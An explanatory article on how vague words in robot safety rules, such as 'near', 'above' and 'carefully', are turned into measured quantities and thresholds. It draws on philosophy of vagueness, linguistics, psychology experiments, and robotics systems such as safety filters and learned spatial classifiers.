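# Vague and context-dependent wording in robot safety rules

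## What makes a safety word vague, and what a robot needs in its place

"Keep the cup away from the laptop" is a typical safety rule for a household robot. People state such rules in ordinary words like "near", "away from", "slowly", "gently" and "carefully". But a robot's controller, the program that sends commands to its motors, works with sensor readings and numbers, as do the algorithms that train robots. A designer or a piece of software therefore has to replace the word with a measured quantity and a threshold, the value that separates following the rule from breaking it. The ordinary meaning of "away from" doesn't include a threshold, and one that suits a cup would be a poor choice for a forklift.

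*Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) traces the puzzle of vague words to Eubulides of Miletus, around 400 BCE, and the question of how many grains make a heap. Philosophers can leave such a threshold undefined, but engineers have to set one when a program has to compare a reading with a number.

### Four choices behind one rule

Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, built a system around almost exactly this rule. Their robot arm may carry a dry sponge over a laptop but not a cup of water, which could spill. Before any robot arm can follow such a rule, someone has to decide what quantity to measure, between which points, in what unit, and what threshold counts as breaking the rule.

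Straight-line distance is a poor measure of the danger. A full cup held 60 cm above a laptop's keyboard is more likely to drip on the keys than a cup standing 20 cm to the side, even though it is farther away. Brunke and colleagues therefore keep the robot's arm out of a column of space that rises from the laptop to beyond the arm's reach.

The distance between two objects depends on which points it is measured between. If a laptop 36 cm wide and a cup 8 cm across sit side by side with their centres 30 cm apart, the gap between their edges is only 8 cm. For this reason, the questions in *BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026), a test of spatial understanding for robots, specify "Measuring from the center of each object". The laptop system uses the position of the end effector, the gripper at the tip of the arm, so it would give the same reading whether the gripper held an espresso cup or a tall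 jug.

In one experiment, whether people kept a reaching robot farther away or let it come closer depended on which part of the robot the distance was measured to. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walk towards 41 seated people, one at a time, who pressed a mouse button when it had come as close as they still found comfortable. When the robot held its arms fully forward, people stopped it about 31 to 36 cm farther away, measured to its body, than when its arms hung down. But the outstretched hands reached 45 cm in front of the torso, so they were some 9 to 14 cm closer to the person than the front of the arms-down robot had been.

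A safety limit can be a number with no unit. Brunke and colleagues describe the forbidden region with a function that equals 1 on the region's surface and more than 1 outside it, and the arm is safe while the function is at least 1. The parameters that set the region's size along each axis are in centimetres, and a value of 1.3 can't be converted to a distance without them.

The question of a threshold arises only then, and usage does not fix an exact one. On an ordinary desk, nobody would accept half a centimetre as "away from the laptop" or insist on five metres. The admissible thresholds, those a competent speaker could accept for the word in that setting, lie somewhere in between.

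### Vagueness, ambiguity and uncertainty

Robotics papers often use "uncertainty", "ambiguity" and "vagueness" interchangeably. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, propose to distinguish them. Uncertainty is incomplete knowledge, as when a robot told to pick up the toy car from under the table cannot see whether the car is there. Ambiguity arises when an expression has two or more distinct interpretations, as "Pick up the apple on the table" does when there are several apples on it. Vagueness belongs to concepts with indeterminate boundaries. "Clean this table thoroughly" is vague because no particular wipe turns a clean table into a thoroughly clean one. In a room with several tables, "Move closer to the table" is both ambiguous about which table is meant and vague about the distance.

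The robot can find the car by moving and looking again, and the right apple by asking which one is meant. Asking about "thoroughly" helps less, since a person who replies "three wipes" has replaced the word with a new instruction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* makes this point with "child". A speaker can resolve the word's ambiguity by saying she meant a young person, not someone's offspring, but she cannot make it literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Listeners would take that as a special liberty for a special purpose. Philosophers call such a sharpened reading a precisification, and judge it by its simplicity, its usefulness and how much ordinary usage it preserves. A figure of 20 cm in a robot's safety code is a precisification of "away from". It can be sensible or dangerous, but no dictionary could show it to be the correct translation.

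Linguists and philosophers disagree about how vagueness relates to ambiguity. Kennedy's *Ambiguity and vagueness* treats them as distinct kinds of uncertainty about interpretation. Égré counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity, because one vague word has many precise readings, but notes that these readings lie close together, as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" do, whereas the two meanings of "bat", the baseball bat and the animal, are unrelated. This difference matters in practice because a robot that picks a slightly different reading of "away from" will be off by a few centimetres, while one that picks the wrong laptop will leave the right one unprotected.

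Confusing vagueness with ambiguity affects what researchers measure. In *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection*, Ding, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected about 22,000 instructions set in more than 700 indoor scenes to test whether models detect ambiguous instructions. Their definition is meant to filter out "acceptable vagueness", yet they classify "the large chair" as ambiguous because the vagueness of "large" can let several chairs fit. A vague adjective can leave the robot with two candidate chairs, but asking "which chair?" settles only the choice of chair and leaves "large" as vague as before. They also kept only the instructions that three annotators unanimously judged ambiguous or unambiguous, which is a sensible way to get clean labels but discards the doubtful cases. Sun and colleagues find a similar gap in KnowNo, a framework for robots that ask for help, which in their assessment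 handles ambiguity and uncertainty but not vagueness.

Better sensors can reduce uncertainty about where an object is, but they don't settle whether a vague word applies to it. Suppose a depth camera puts the cup 20 cm from the laptop, give or take 2 cm. A laser scanner might cut the error to a millimetre, but it would still be unclear whether a cup at exactly 20.0 cm is "away from" the laptop. Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme (2021) make the same distinction for pictures in *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness*: a sharper image or more context can often settle an ambiguous or under-specified question, but a borderline heap stays borderline even for someone who has counted every grain. Some philosophers hold that a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it lies, in which case a laser scanner wouldn't find it either.

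People can also recognise borderline cases, so their disagreement about them is more than noise. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied yes-or-no questions about photographs that depended on words like "cloudy", "young" and "new". In one of their two datasets, at least one of the ten people answering disagreed with the rest on about half of the questions. When the researchers gave people a slider from "no" to "yes", the answers ranged smoothly from one end to the other, and people agreed fairly well even about the pictures in the middle. A program that accepts only true or false cannot record that a case is borderline.

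### Vagueness and context dependence

The threshold for "near" is different for a cup and a forklift. This is context dependence, in which a word's threshold changes with the object, the task, the setting or the speaker. People often blame it for problems caused by vagueness, which remains even when the context is fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "tall". Even if it is narrowed to "tall for an eighteenth-century French man", some men are still borderline. Suppose we fix the forklift's model and load, a walking pace, and a pedestrian facing the other way. Half a metre is near and thirty metres is not, but competent speakers can still hesitate or disagree about three metres.

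A phrase can also depend on context without being vague. The threshold for "over the posted speed limit" changes from road to road, but there are no borderline cases, so a robot only needs to look up the limit for the road it is on. For "near", the robot also has to look up the context, but someone must still set a cutoff among the borderline cases.

Gao and colleagues show both effects in one study. From the recorded stopping distances, they estimated how far away the robot must stay for 80 per cent of people not to stop it. This distance ranged from 0.88 m to 1.47 m depending on the position of the arms, with the robot, its speed and its path unchanged. Doubling the width of the room had no detectable effect on stopping distance, though it did affect how comfortable people felt. It would have been hard to predict that arm position would matter more than room width. The estimate uses a percentage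 because people disagreed even about a single arm position. The volunteers came from a university community and averaged 25 years of age, so the figures may not apply to a hospital ward.

### Where the number goes

Engineers usually begin by rewriting the rule as a predicate, such as near(robot, person), which is either true or false of the things it names. They then put the threshold in a cost function, used while the robot is learning, or in a filter, used while it is moving.

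A cost is a number that scores how unsafe a state or action is, separate from the reward for doing the task. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses about the simplest cost possible, which is 1 when two agents are closer than 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The 0.2 threshold replaces the vague word. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same scheme for a household robot, with a cost of 1 at the time step where an action violates a safety predicate.

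A constraint is a condition the robot's behaviour has to meet, and in training it is usually a cap on the total cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated training tasks, assigns a cost of 1 whenever a robot exceeds a speed limit, and counts a trained policy as safe if its total cost per episode stays below a "cost threshold" of 25. The two terms are easy to confuse, but the speed limit defines "too fast" and the cost threshold sets how much speeding to tolerate, so a robot that speeds on 24 steps of every episode still counts as safe.

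A safety filter sits between the robot's policy and its motors and changes commands only as much as needed to meet stated constraints. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) describes one for a mobile robot that takes rules in everyday language, such as "do not go beneath tables". A language model turns each rule into a form with five fields: the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. The filter simulates possible paths and intervenes when the planned one would bring the robot inside the buffer or over a speed limit. The language model chooses the buffer distance, and if it writes 0.5 in that field, the filter enforces exactly 0.5.

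Two other kinds of model use camera images. A vision-language model takes images and text and judges what a scene contains. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) describes using one to score a camera image against the sentence "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". Anyone who wants a yes or no must also choose a threshold for this score, because it isn't in metres. A vision-language-action model maps camera images and an instruction to motor commands, with no explicit distance or speed limit that an engineer could inspect.

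*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a filter behind a model of this last kind. A vision-language model names the most critical obstacle, for example "Red milk carton", and other software finds it in the image. The filter then encloses the obstacle and the gripper in two egg-shaped volumes and keeps the volumes from touching. Nobody typed in a clearance, but the filter still has a threshold of zero distance between the volumes, and the real gap depends on how closely the volumes fit the objects. Before fitting, the software discards the 20 per cent of measured points farthest from the obstacle's centre to remove stray readings. If some of those points belonged to the carton, part of the carton may stick out of its volume.

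### Safety words by what they measure

| Word | Quantity | Usual unit | Still open besides the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| "near", "away from" | distance | metres | the two end points; straight line or along the floor |
| "above", "under" | direction from an object | degrees, or metres past its edge | how far the region spreads sideways |
| "slowly" | speed | metres per second | speed of the base, the gripper or the load |
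| "gently" | force | newtons | peak or sustained force, and at which point of contact |
| "carefully" | none named | none | the quantity itself |

Real instructions often contain more than one of these words. "Reduce speed near the sofa", an example from Feng and colleagues, needs both a speed and a distance at which the lower speed begins. They also want robots to follow "be quiet around the bed", but their form has no field for sound, so the language model has to express quiet as distance or speed. The form also has no field for force, which "gently" would need. The vision-language-action model in Hu and colleagues' system outputs commands consisting of a velocity, a rotation and a gripper setting, so it has no separate number for "gently" either.

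"Carefully" is the hardest of these words to make precise. Égré notes that vagueness can affect which features count towards a word and how much each one weighs, as well as where the threshold lies. Feng and colleagues, for example, let the robot satisfy "be extra careful near stairs" by either keeping its distance or keeping its speed down. Their formula takes the larger of the two margins, which means comparing metres with metres per second, so the safety score depends partly on the engineer's choice of units.

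Brunke and colleagues interpret caution as a limit on how fast the gripper may approach a forbidden region. In one demonstration, the cautious setting cut the permitted rate to a quarter of the normal one at any given margin. Both readings are reasonable, and a robot could satisfy either while violating the other. The language model in their system has only two labels, caution and no caution, so "extra careful" and "careful" would get the same label.

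## Four ways to represent a vague word mathematically

"Near" is easier to work with than "carefully" because it refers to a quantity, distance. But even after choosing the two points to measure between, an engineer can relate the distance to the word in several ways, including a fixed threshold, a degree between 0 and 1, a probability, and a set of admissible thresholds.

Suppose three people share a workshop with a robot whose rule is "don't go near people". One of them stops calling the robot "near" a person when it is 0.3 m away, another at 0.5 m, and the third at 0.9 m. The robot is now 0.6 m from a visitor, and its controller must decide whether that is allowed.

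### A fixed threshold

The simplest representation compares the distance d with a threshold θ:

near(d) is true if d < θ, and false otherwise

A designer who averages the three users' figures gets a θ of 0.57 m. A robot 0.6 m from the visitor is then 3 cm too far away to count as near, and the controller lets it continue as it would at ten metres. A cautious designer would set θ to 0.9 m, and the same formula would make the robot back away 30 cm. The formula doesn't represent the users' disagreement, so the designer can only allow for it through the choice of θ.

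The sorites paradox, or puzzle of the heap, shows why any exact θ looks arbitrary. A robot 1 cm from a person is near, and moving a near robot one centimetre farther away doesn't seem to stop it being near. Repeating that step 999 times leads to the absurd conclusion that a robot ten metres away is near. But in standard logic, anyone who rejects the step must accept that nearness ends at some particular centimetre, and the way people use the word doesn't seem to determine which one.

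Epistemicists, the philosophers who believe in a hidden sharp boundary, accept this consequence. Roy Sorensen's *Vagueness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes how Timothy Williamson uses a margin for error to explain why nobody can find the boundary. People know that a word applies to a case only if it also applies to slightly different cases, since otherwise they are right by luck. An engineer can use this idea without believing in hidden boundaries. A robot can rely on "not near" only at distances well clear of any plausible boundary, and 0.6 m is not well clear of 0.9 m.

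A practical answer to the charge of arbitrariness is also that a program that either brakes or doesn't has to switch somewhere, and anyone can read, test and argue about a written threshold. The drawback is that the program gives opposite answers for 0.56 m and 0.58 m but the same answer for 0.58 m and 5 m.

### A degree between 0 and 1

Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, proposed a kind of class that has no sharp edge. A function gives each object a grade of membership between 0 and 1, so that a distance can belong to "near" to some extent. The three users' answers suggest one such function. All of them call the robot near at less than 0.3 m, so the degree there is 1, and none of them does from 0.9 m outwards, so there it is 0. In between, a straight line is the simplest choice:

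degree of near(d) = (0.9 − d) / 0.6, for d from 0.3 m to 0.9 m

At 0.6 m the degree is 0.5.

It is less clear how a controller should use such a number. This function gives a degree of 0.6 at a distance of 0.54 m. The degree is a position on a scale, not a probability or the share of people who would call the robot near, since only one of the three users would. It has no effect until an engineer writes a rule that uses it. One such rule multiplies the robot's top speed by 1 minus the degree, so the robot moves at 40 per cent of top speed when it is 0.54 m from the visitor and at half speed when it is 0.6 m away.

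This works well for speed because the robot slows smoothly as it approaches, with no jump at 0.57 m. But the workshop's rule was a prohibition, and moving at half speed neither obeys nor breaks it. If the controller needs a yes or no, the designer must choose a cutoff for the degree. A cautious designer would count any degree above 0 as near, which returns the robot to a threshold of 0.9 m.

Philosophers object that degrees of truth replace one artificial line between true and false with infinitely many, such as the line between a degree of 0.5 and anything higher. Sorensen quotes Mark Sainsbury's verdict that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", and also gives a possible reply. A straight line is a bad model of a circle and a triangle isn't much better, but polygons with more sides get closer. This reply works better for controllers than for a theory of truth, because a slightly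 wrong degree makes the robot move slightly too fast, whereas a slightly wrong fixed threshold can reverse the decision.

A more technical objection is that this logic can give a degree above 0 to a claim with several parts that should be plainly false. In the usual version, "A and B" gets the lower of the two degrees, and "not A" gets 1 minus the degree of A. Suppose the robot is 0.4 m from one person and 0.6 m from another. The claim that it is near the farther person but not near the closer one should get 0. It gets 0.17, because "near" has a degree of 0.5 at 0.6 m and "not near" has a degree of 0.17 at 0.4 m.

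Fine (1975) made this argument in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* with a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both borderline, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. If the blob is also borderline small, "the blob is pink and small" is borderline. Both parts are borderline in each combined sentence, so no rule based only on the status of the parts can give both answers. Fine called logical ties between borderline claims, like the one between pink and red, penumbral connections. The problem can arise in a controller that combines "near the stove" with "not near the exit", but not in one that uses one degree at a time to set a speed.

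### A probability that the speaker's threshold is larger

Another approach assumes that each speaker uses "near" with an exact threshold, which the listener doesn't know. The number attached to the word is then the probability that the threshold lies beyond the measured distance:

P(near at d) = P(θ > d)

If each of the three users is equally likely to have given the rule, the probability that a robot at 0.6 m counts as near is 1/3, because only one user's threshold is above 0.6 m. In the two-person case, the probability that the robot is near only the farther person is correctly zero, because any threshold above 0.6 m is also above 0.4 m.

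The controller can then combine the probability with the consequences of each choice. Suppose the delay from backing off does harm c and breaking the rule does harm k. With a probability of 1/3, backing off is worthwhile when k/3 is greater than c, meaning that a breach is more than three times as bad as the delay. A robot carrying boiling water should therefore retreat, while one carrying towels perhaps need not. This representation keeps the seriousness of a mistake separate from the meaning of the word.

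A robot often has no list of users and their thresholds. Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed a model of how a listener could infer a speaker's threshold from the fact that the speaker chose the word at all. Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues (2022), in *Pragmatic reasoning and semantic convention*, explain it with the sentence "that pole is long". On hearing it, the listener estimates the pole's length ℓ and the threshold θ together:

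P(ℓ, θ | "long") ∝ P("long" | ℓ, θ) × P(ℓ) × P(θ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right is the probability that a sensible speaker would say "long" of a pole of that length, given that threshold. The second is the listener's prior belief about pole lengths, and the third is the listener's prior belief about thresholds, which the model assumes is uniform. The model gives a low probability to a threshold that 75 per cent of the poles in a shop exceed, because the listener would learn very little from the word, and to one that only 1 per cent exceed, because the claim would be too strong. Most of the probability falls on thresholds somewhat above the average length.

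Xiang and colleagues tested this model and a related one against people's judgements. To measure prior beliefs, they showed 97 people 48 sets of pictures, each containing five versions of an object, such as candles of different heights, and asked which version was most likely. They also collected judgements of whether a description was true of an object, and estimates of what an object would be like given its description. The models predicted the truth judgements less well than the estimates, mainly because they put the thresholds in the wrong places. That is a drawback for safety rules, because deciding whether a robot at 0.6 m has broken "don't go near people" means judging whether "near" is true of that distance.

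Another objection is that speakers may have no exact threshold to be uncertain about. A user who says 0.5 m today might say 0.6 m tomorrow. Sorensen reports that Stephen Schiffer denies that ordinary probability applies to vague words at all. Schiffer holds that if Donald is borderline old and borderline bald, we should be as confident that he is both old and bald as we are of each claim alone. In ordinary probability, adding a second uncertain claim usually lowers confidence.

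For a robot, the best reply is probably to attach the probability to something observable. "There is a one in three chance that the person who gave the rule would call this near" is a forecast about behaviour, and an engineer can check it without assuming that anyone has an exact figure in mind. The study by Gao and colleagues gives a figure of this kind, the distance at which 80 per cent of people let the humanoid robot continue. Such a figure is only as reliable as the sample of people behind it, and three users are a very small sample.

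### A set of admissible thresholds

Fine's own solution keeps every admissible threshold and asks what they agree on. A vague sentence is true if it is true on all admissible ways of making it completely precise, and false if it is false on all of them. Otherwise it is neither. Philosophers call this supervaluation. For a set T of thresholds:

- near(d) is true if d < θ for every θ in T
- near(d) is false if d ≥ θ for every θ in T
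- in all other cases near(d) is neither true nor false

If T contains the users' three thresholds (0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 m), "the robot is near" is neither true nor false at 0.6 m. "The robot is near or it is not near" is still true, because it is true at every threshold. The claim that the robot is near only the farther of two people is false, because it is false at every threshold.

A cautious controller would treat the rule as satisfied only when "not near" is true, so it would move the robot back to 0.9 m. Sorensen argues similarly that if you concede that a ferry is a borderline case of "seaworthy", you concede that you don't know it is seaworthy, and you aren't entitled to believe that it is.

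The cautious distance depends on whether an instruction requires or forbids nearness. A robot told to stay near a toddler would be certain to comply only within 0.3 m. A robot that used a single threshold of 0.57 m would fail to satisfy some people under either instruction.

The table compares the four representations at other distances.

| Distance | Fixed threshold of 0.57 m | Degree | Probability | Set of thresholds |
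|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | near | 1 | 1 | near |
| 0.4 m | near | 0.83 | 2/3 | neither |
| 0.6 m | not near | 0.5 | 1/3 | neither |
| 0.8 m | not near | 0.17 | 1/3 | neither |
| 1.0 m | not near | 0 | 0 | not near |

None of the three users has a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 m, so the probability is the same at both distances. The degree falls over that range only because the designer drew a straight line.

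If the robot has room to keep 0.9 m away, a cautious enough designer can get the same behaviour from any of the four. The choice matters more in a narrow aisle, where the robot has to pass at 0.4 or 0.6 m. The degree and the probability both favour 0.6 m. Supervaluation gives "neither" for both distances, so it doesn't rank them, although a controller could count how many thresholds each distance satisfies.

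The main practical objection to supervaluation is that the most extreme admissible threshold determines how far away the robot must stay. If a fourth user calls the robot near at anything under 3 m, the cautious controller has to keep it 3 m away, and in many workshops it couldn't work at all. Somebody must decide whether 3 m is an admissible threshold for "near" in that setting. Fine gives no test for this and officially treats admissibility as primitive, which means the theory uses the notion without defining it. The edge of the admissible set is also vague, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness.

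The designer's task gets a little easier, though, because people who can't agree between 0.5 and 0.6 m may readily agree that 10 m is too far to count as near. The two possible mistakes also have different consequences when a rule forbids nearness. Including too large a threshold in the set wastes space, while leaving out a reasonable user's threshold lets the robot come too close.

Philosophers also object to what supervaluationists must say about where nearness ends. It ends at some centimetre on every admissible threshold, so they must call it true that there is such a centimetre, while denying that any particular centimetre is the one. Sorensen describes this as a worry about the theory's honesty. This objection matters little for a controller, which only has to check whether a given distance passes at every threshold. Some planning methods keep using several thresholds in this way until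 the robot has chosen its path.

### How context moves the threshold

None of the four representations explains why the users' figures would be larger for a forklift. Linguists explain part of this with comparison classes, the groups of things a speaker judges against. Xiang and colleagues note that a two-metre pole may count as long beside shorter poles but not beside longer ones, and that a long pole is normally longer than a long knife. In Qing and Franke's (2014) model, the use of an adjective depends on the statistics of a comparison class that people can see. The thresholds are conventions that a community settles on because they help listeners, whereas in Lassiter and Goodman's model each listener infers a threshold each time.

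A comparison class narrows the range of thresholds but still leaves borderline cases, as with "tall". In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a shopper choosing among garden poles marked from 1 to 3 m in one-centimetre steps would hesitate to call some of them either long or not long.

Some adjectives depend on context much less. Kennedy and other linguists call these absolute adjectives, such as "empty" and "bent", and distinguish them from relative ones, such as "long" and "heavy". An absolute adjective has a scale with an end point, which can set its threshold. Strictly speaking, a theatre is empty when it has no people in it, and a pole is bent when it has any bend at all. The two kinds of adjective also accept different modifiers. "Completely empty" and "slightly bent" are natural, but "completely long" isn't, and "slightly long" works only if it means slightly too long. "Near" isn't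 a standard example in this literature, but "completely near" sounds just as odd, which suggests that "near" is relative.

A designer can use a fixed threshold to represent "Enter the aisle only when it is empty", because "empty" means zero people. "Quiet" has no such built-in threshold, so a fixed one would represent "Enter the aisle only when it is quiet" less well. Even absolute words like "empty" have loose uses. In an example from Xiang and colleagues, a theatre owner complaining to the manager of a band that drew no crowd can call the house "empty" when a few seats are occupied. The owner couldn't say so to a detective who wants to know whether a murder suspect was in the audience. A robot checking an aisle for people needs the strict sense that the detective needs, in which "empty" means that no one is there.

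### How people apply spatial words

Psychologists have measured how well spatial words fit different positions. In an influential 1996 account, Gordon Logan and Daniel Sadler proposed that each spatial word has a template, which people mentally centre on the reference object, such as the laptop in "left of the laptop". The template makes the word three-valued by dividing space into three regions: good straight along the named direction, acceptable at angles up to 90 degrees from it, and bad beyond that.

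In *A Pragmatic Model of Spatial Language*, Vanooteghem and Schaeken object that the template theory doesn't explain where the regions come from, and that the sharp boundaries between them look arbitrary. They replace the regions with a degree of truth that falls along a bell-shaped curve as the angle grows. They then add a model of how likely a speaker is to choose each description, and use it to predict people's ratings.

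They tested it on 20 people, who saw pairs of objects on an invisible seven-by-seven grid. In one task, people rated how well a description such as "to the left of" fitted, on a continuous scale from 0 to 1. Ratings fell as the angle grew, with strong statistical support. Distance made no detectable difference when only the two objects were present. When the researchers put a third object right beside the reference object, in the ideal position, ratings fell overall, and there was moderate evidence that they fell further with distance. Individuals varied a good deal, and some showed none of these effects.

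In another task, the same people judged descriptions true or false. Nearly all answered "true" on almost every trial, so the researchers couldn't analyse the answers. The researchers had tested each of the four basic directions on the 21 squares that make up the named side of the grid, so "true" was a reasonable answer even for a square far off the ideal line. A robot that learned "left of" from these answers would accept half the table. If it learned from the ratings instead, it could identify the positions people consider good examples, but it would have no threshold for deciding whether a position counts as "left of".

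Ullman, Xu and Goodman (2016) studied the word "near" in *The Pragmatics of Spatial Language*. They showed 49 people maps of a small city with a red quarter, a blue quarter and a plaza, told them, for instance, that a flower grew "near the Plaza", and asked them to click where it was. In their model, "near" a region literally means outside it but within a distance d of its edge, which gives an even band around the region. The value of d is uncertain, anywhere from 10 to 30 pixels on a map 500 pixels wide.

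For 11 of the 12 combinations of map and region, people's clicks were spread unevenly around the region, and the pattern changed when the researchers moved the plaza. When the plaza partly occupied the left side of the blue quarter, guesses for "near the Blue Quarter" moved away from that side, presumably because a speaker would have described a flower there as near the plaza. A model of a listener who considers what else the speaker could have said matched people better than the literal model in 26 of 28 comparisons. It still made mistakes, and in one case put much of its probability inside the red quarter, which people avoided.

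Applying these results to safety rules requires some care. Ullman and colleagues asked people to guess where a flower was most likely to be, and the neighbouring regions helped them narrow down the answer. But a robot told to stay away from the blue quarter has to avoid the whole band, including the side by the plaza. Similarly, an extra mug beside a laptop may change how well "left of the laptop" describes a cup, but it doesn't change where spilled water would go.

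### Learning "near" and "to" from people's commands

A robot can also learn a spatial word from examples, so no designer has to write its predicate by hand. *Generalized Grounding Graphs* (Kollar, Tellex and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that does this. It splits a command such as "put the pallet on the truck" into phrases. For each phrase, a trained classifier estimates the probability that the words match a particular object, place or path. The system multiplies these probabilities and looks for the combination of objects and actions with the highest product.

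The classifiers use measurements, including distances. The software divides each continuous measurement into ranges and pairs every range with every word in the training commands, which produces 147,274 yes-or-no features. One might be "the distance is in this range and the phrase contains 'near'". Training finds a weight for each feature, so the learned meaning of "near" changes in steps with distance. For phrases about movement, such as "to the truck", the features include how far a path goes towards the landmark and the path's average distance from the landmark.

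For the main experiment, 45 people watched 22 videos of a simulated forklift and typed a total of 285 commands that would make an expert driver do the same things. The researchers labelled what the phrases referred to, and made wrong examples mostly by pairing phrases with random objects, places or paths. They trained on 70 per cent of the data and tested on commands for videos not used in training.

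The classifiers were right for 91 per cent of noun phrases, 81 per cent of phrases describing a path, and 70 per cent of phrases describing a place, a group that would include "near the trailer". The researchers scored phrases by type, not word by word. They trace many of the errors in place phrases to examples like "just to the right of the furthest skid of tires", which depend on a point of view or a comparison with other objects.

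The system also planned whole actions from the test commands, and new viewers judged whether the forklift had done what each command said. They agreed that it had for 47 per cent of the commands, compared with 28 per cent when the system chose actions at random and 91 per cent for the videos that had prompted the commands. For the 30 commands the system was most confident about, the figure was 63 per cent. Its probabilities therefore gave some indication of when it was right, which makes the meaning of a figure like 0.6 clearer than that of a hand-drawn degree.

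The wrong examples used random places in the depot, which are usually a long way from the trailer, so the classifier was probably trained on few cases just beyond the edge of "near", where a safety rule needs it to be accurate. The learned meaning also comes from one setting. The forklift's "near" would cover an entire tabletop, and Kollar and colleagues collected a separate set of training commands, such as "Put the red block near the blue block", for a household robot that moved blocks on a table.

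## Thresholds chosen by designers

An engineer can also skip the training examples and write the meaning of "near" into the robot's code. Several recent systems do this and use a language model or vision-language model only to pick the words that apply, such as "above" or "around", from a short fixed list. Code written in advance then turns each word into a region or a speed limit. In a 2026 student project at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, a vision-language model converts the instruction and camera images into predicates, other software fits simple shapes to the objects, and a filter corrects the robot's movements.

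The engineer sets a measurable distance, and the model uses common sense to pick the objects it applies to, including ones the engineer never thought of. However, the engineer sets the distance before the model picks the object, so one definition of "around" may have to serve for a person, a forklift and a wet-floor sign.

Some systems leave the choice of a number until later. *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a library of 93 written safety rules and a small trained model that selects the ones that apply to a tabletop scene. In one demonstration, the robot had to put a ball into a brush pot with a bottle nearby. The safer plan first moved the bottle with the command Put(bottle, away from ball). This command doesn't include a distance, so the software that carries it out has to supply one.

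Choosing from such a long list is hard. On 150 new combinations of task and scene, the model found only 37 per cent of the rules that applied, and 40 per cent of its selections were correct. A second model inspects each plan and can add missing rules.

### "Above" and "caution" as formulas

Brunke and colleagues use a much shorter list in their laptop system. Software builds a 3D map from 50 to 200 camera images with depth readings and labels each object in it. The system then prompts GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, about one object at a time, with a description of the scene and the name of the object in the gripper. GPT-4o outputs which of 12 spatial relations would be unsafe, whether the arm should be cautious near the object, and whether the gripper may rotate freely. The system repeats the prompts about spatial relations and uses the majority answer. For a cup of water and a laptop,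 the outputs are "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation", with no numbers.

Code then builds the forbidden region. For "above", it copies the points measured on the laptop, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth rounded shape around both sets of points. It can fit separate shapes to the keyboard and the screen, so the region matches the laptop more closely.

Because the copy moves straight up, the sides of the column are roughly over the laptop's edges. The filter checks the gripper's position, so an 8 cm cup whose centre is just outside the column can overhang the laptop by almost 4 cm. That may be a fair reading of "above", but the danger of a spill probably extends a little beyond the column.

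The filter uses a margin h, the region's shape function minus 1, which is 0 on the surface and positive outside. Forty-five times a second, the filter adjusts the requested motor command, if necessary, to satisfy this condition, known as a control barrier condition:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, which is negative when the gripper approaches the region. The function α is 0 when h is 0 and grows with h. The margin may therefore shrink quickly when the gripper is far away, slowly when it is close, and not at all at the surface.

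The cautious setting cuts the limit on how fast the margin may fall to a quarter because the designers set α(h) to h² normally and h²/4 with caution. At a margin of 0.5, the margin may fall by up to 0.25 per second normally and 0.0625 per second with caution. Falling from 0.5 to 0.25 takes at least 2 seconds normally and 8 seconds with caution.

The gripper's speed limit in centimetres per second also depends on the region's size. Suppose the region is a simple ellipsoid that extends 20 cm from its centre towards the gripper. A margin of 0.5 then corresponds to a point 4.5 cm outside the surface, where the gripper may move straight towards the region at up to 2 cm per second, or 0.5 cm per second with caution. If the region extends 40 cm instead, the limits at the same 4.5 cm are half as high. The arm has to approach a large object more slowly than an equally delicate small one because of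 how the formula measures the margin.

The factor of a quarter is a design choice too. The framework accepts any factor between 0 and 1, and one half would also have been a reasonable reading of "caution". The language model normally assigns the caution label, but Brunke and colleagues switched it by hand in this demonstration to compare both settings on the same constraint.

The filter treats the column above the laptop as a strict limit, but it handles "constrained rotation" by adding a penalty for tilting or turning the cup, so that it can still find a command when the limits conflict. The designer sets the weight of that penalty. In a test, the gripper's median turning speed was 75 per cent lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge, which it could rotate freely.

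To test GPT-4o's part of the work, the researchers wrote more than 50 correct constraints for various objects and scenes. With a single prompt for all the constraints, GPT-4o found 78 per cent of the correct ones (its recall), but only 29 per cent of those it listed were correct (its precision). With a separate prompt for each question, recall rose to 99 per cent and precision to 60 per cent, so for every 100 constraints the arm needed, GPT-4o found 99 and added 66 unnecessary ones. The extra constraints limited the robot's movement somewhat, which is usually a smaller problem than a missed hazard.

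The researchers also adjusted the final prompt until it was accurate enough on a validation set, so the prompt may work less well in unfamiliar scenes. A newer model would probably name fewer unnecessary constraints. But it wouldn't change the width of the column or the factor of a quarter, because the model doesn't choose either.

The researchers then steered the arm through three scenes, with five runs for each combination of scene and held object. They tested the arm with no filter, with a filter that only prevents collisions and similar mechanical problems, and with the full filter. The table gives the average share of time steps in which the arm broke at least one constraint.

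| Scene | Held object | No filter | Collision filter | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Books | cup of water | 70% | 65% | 0% |
| Laptop and books | nothing | 36% | 0% | 0% |
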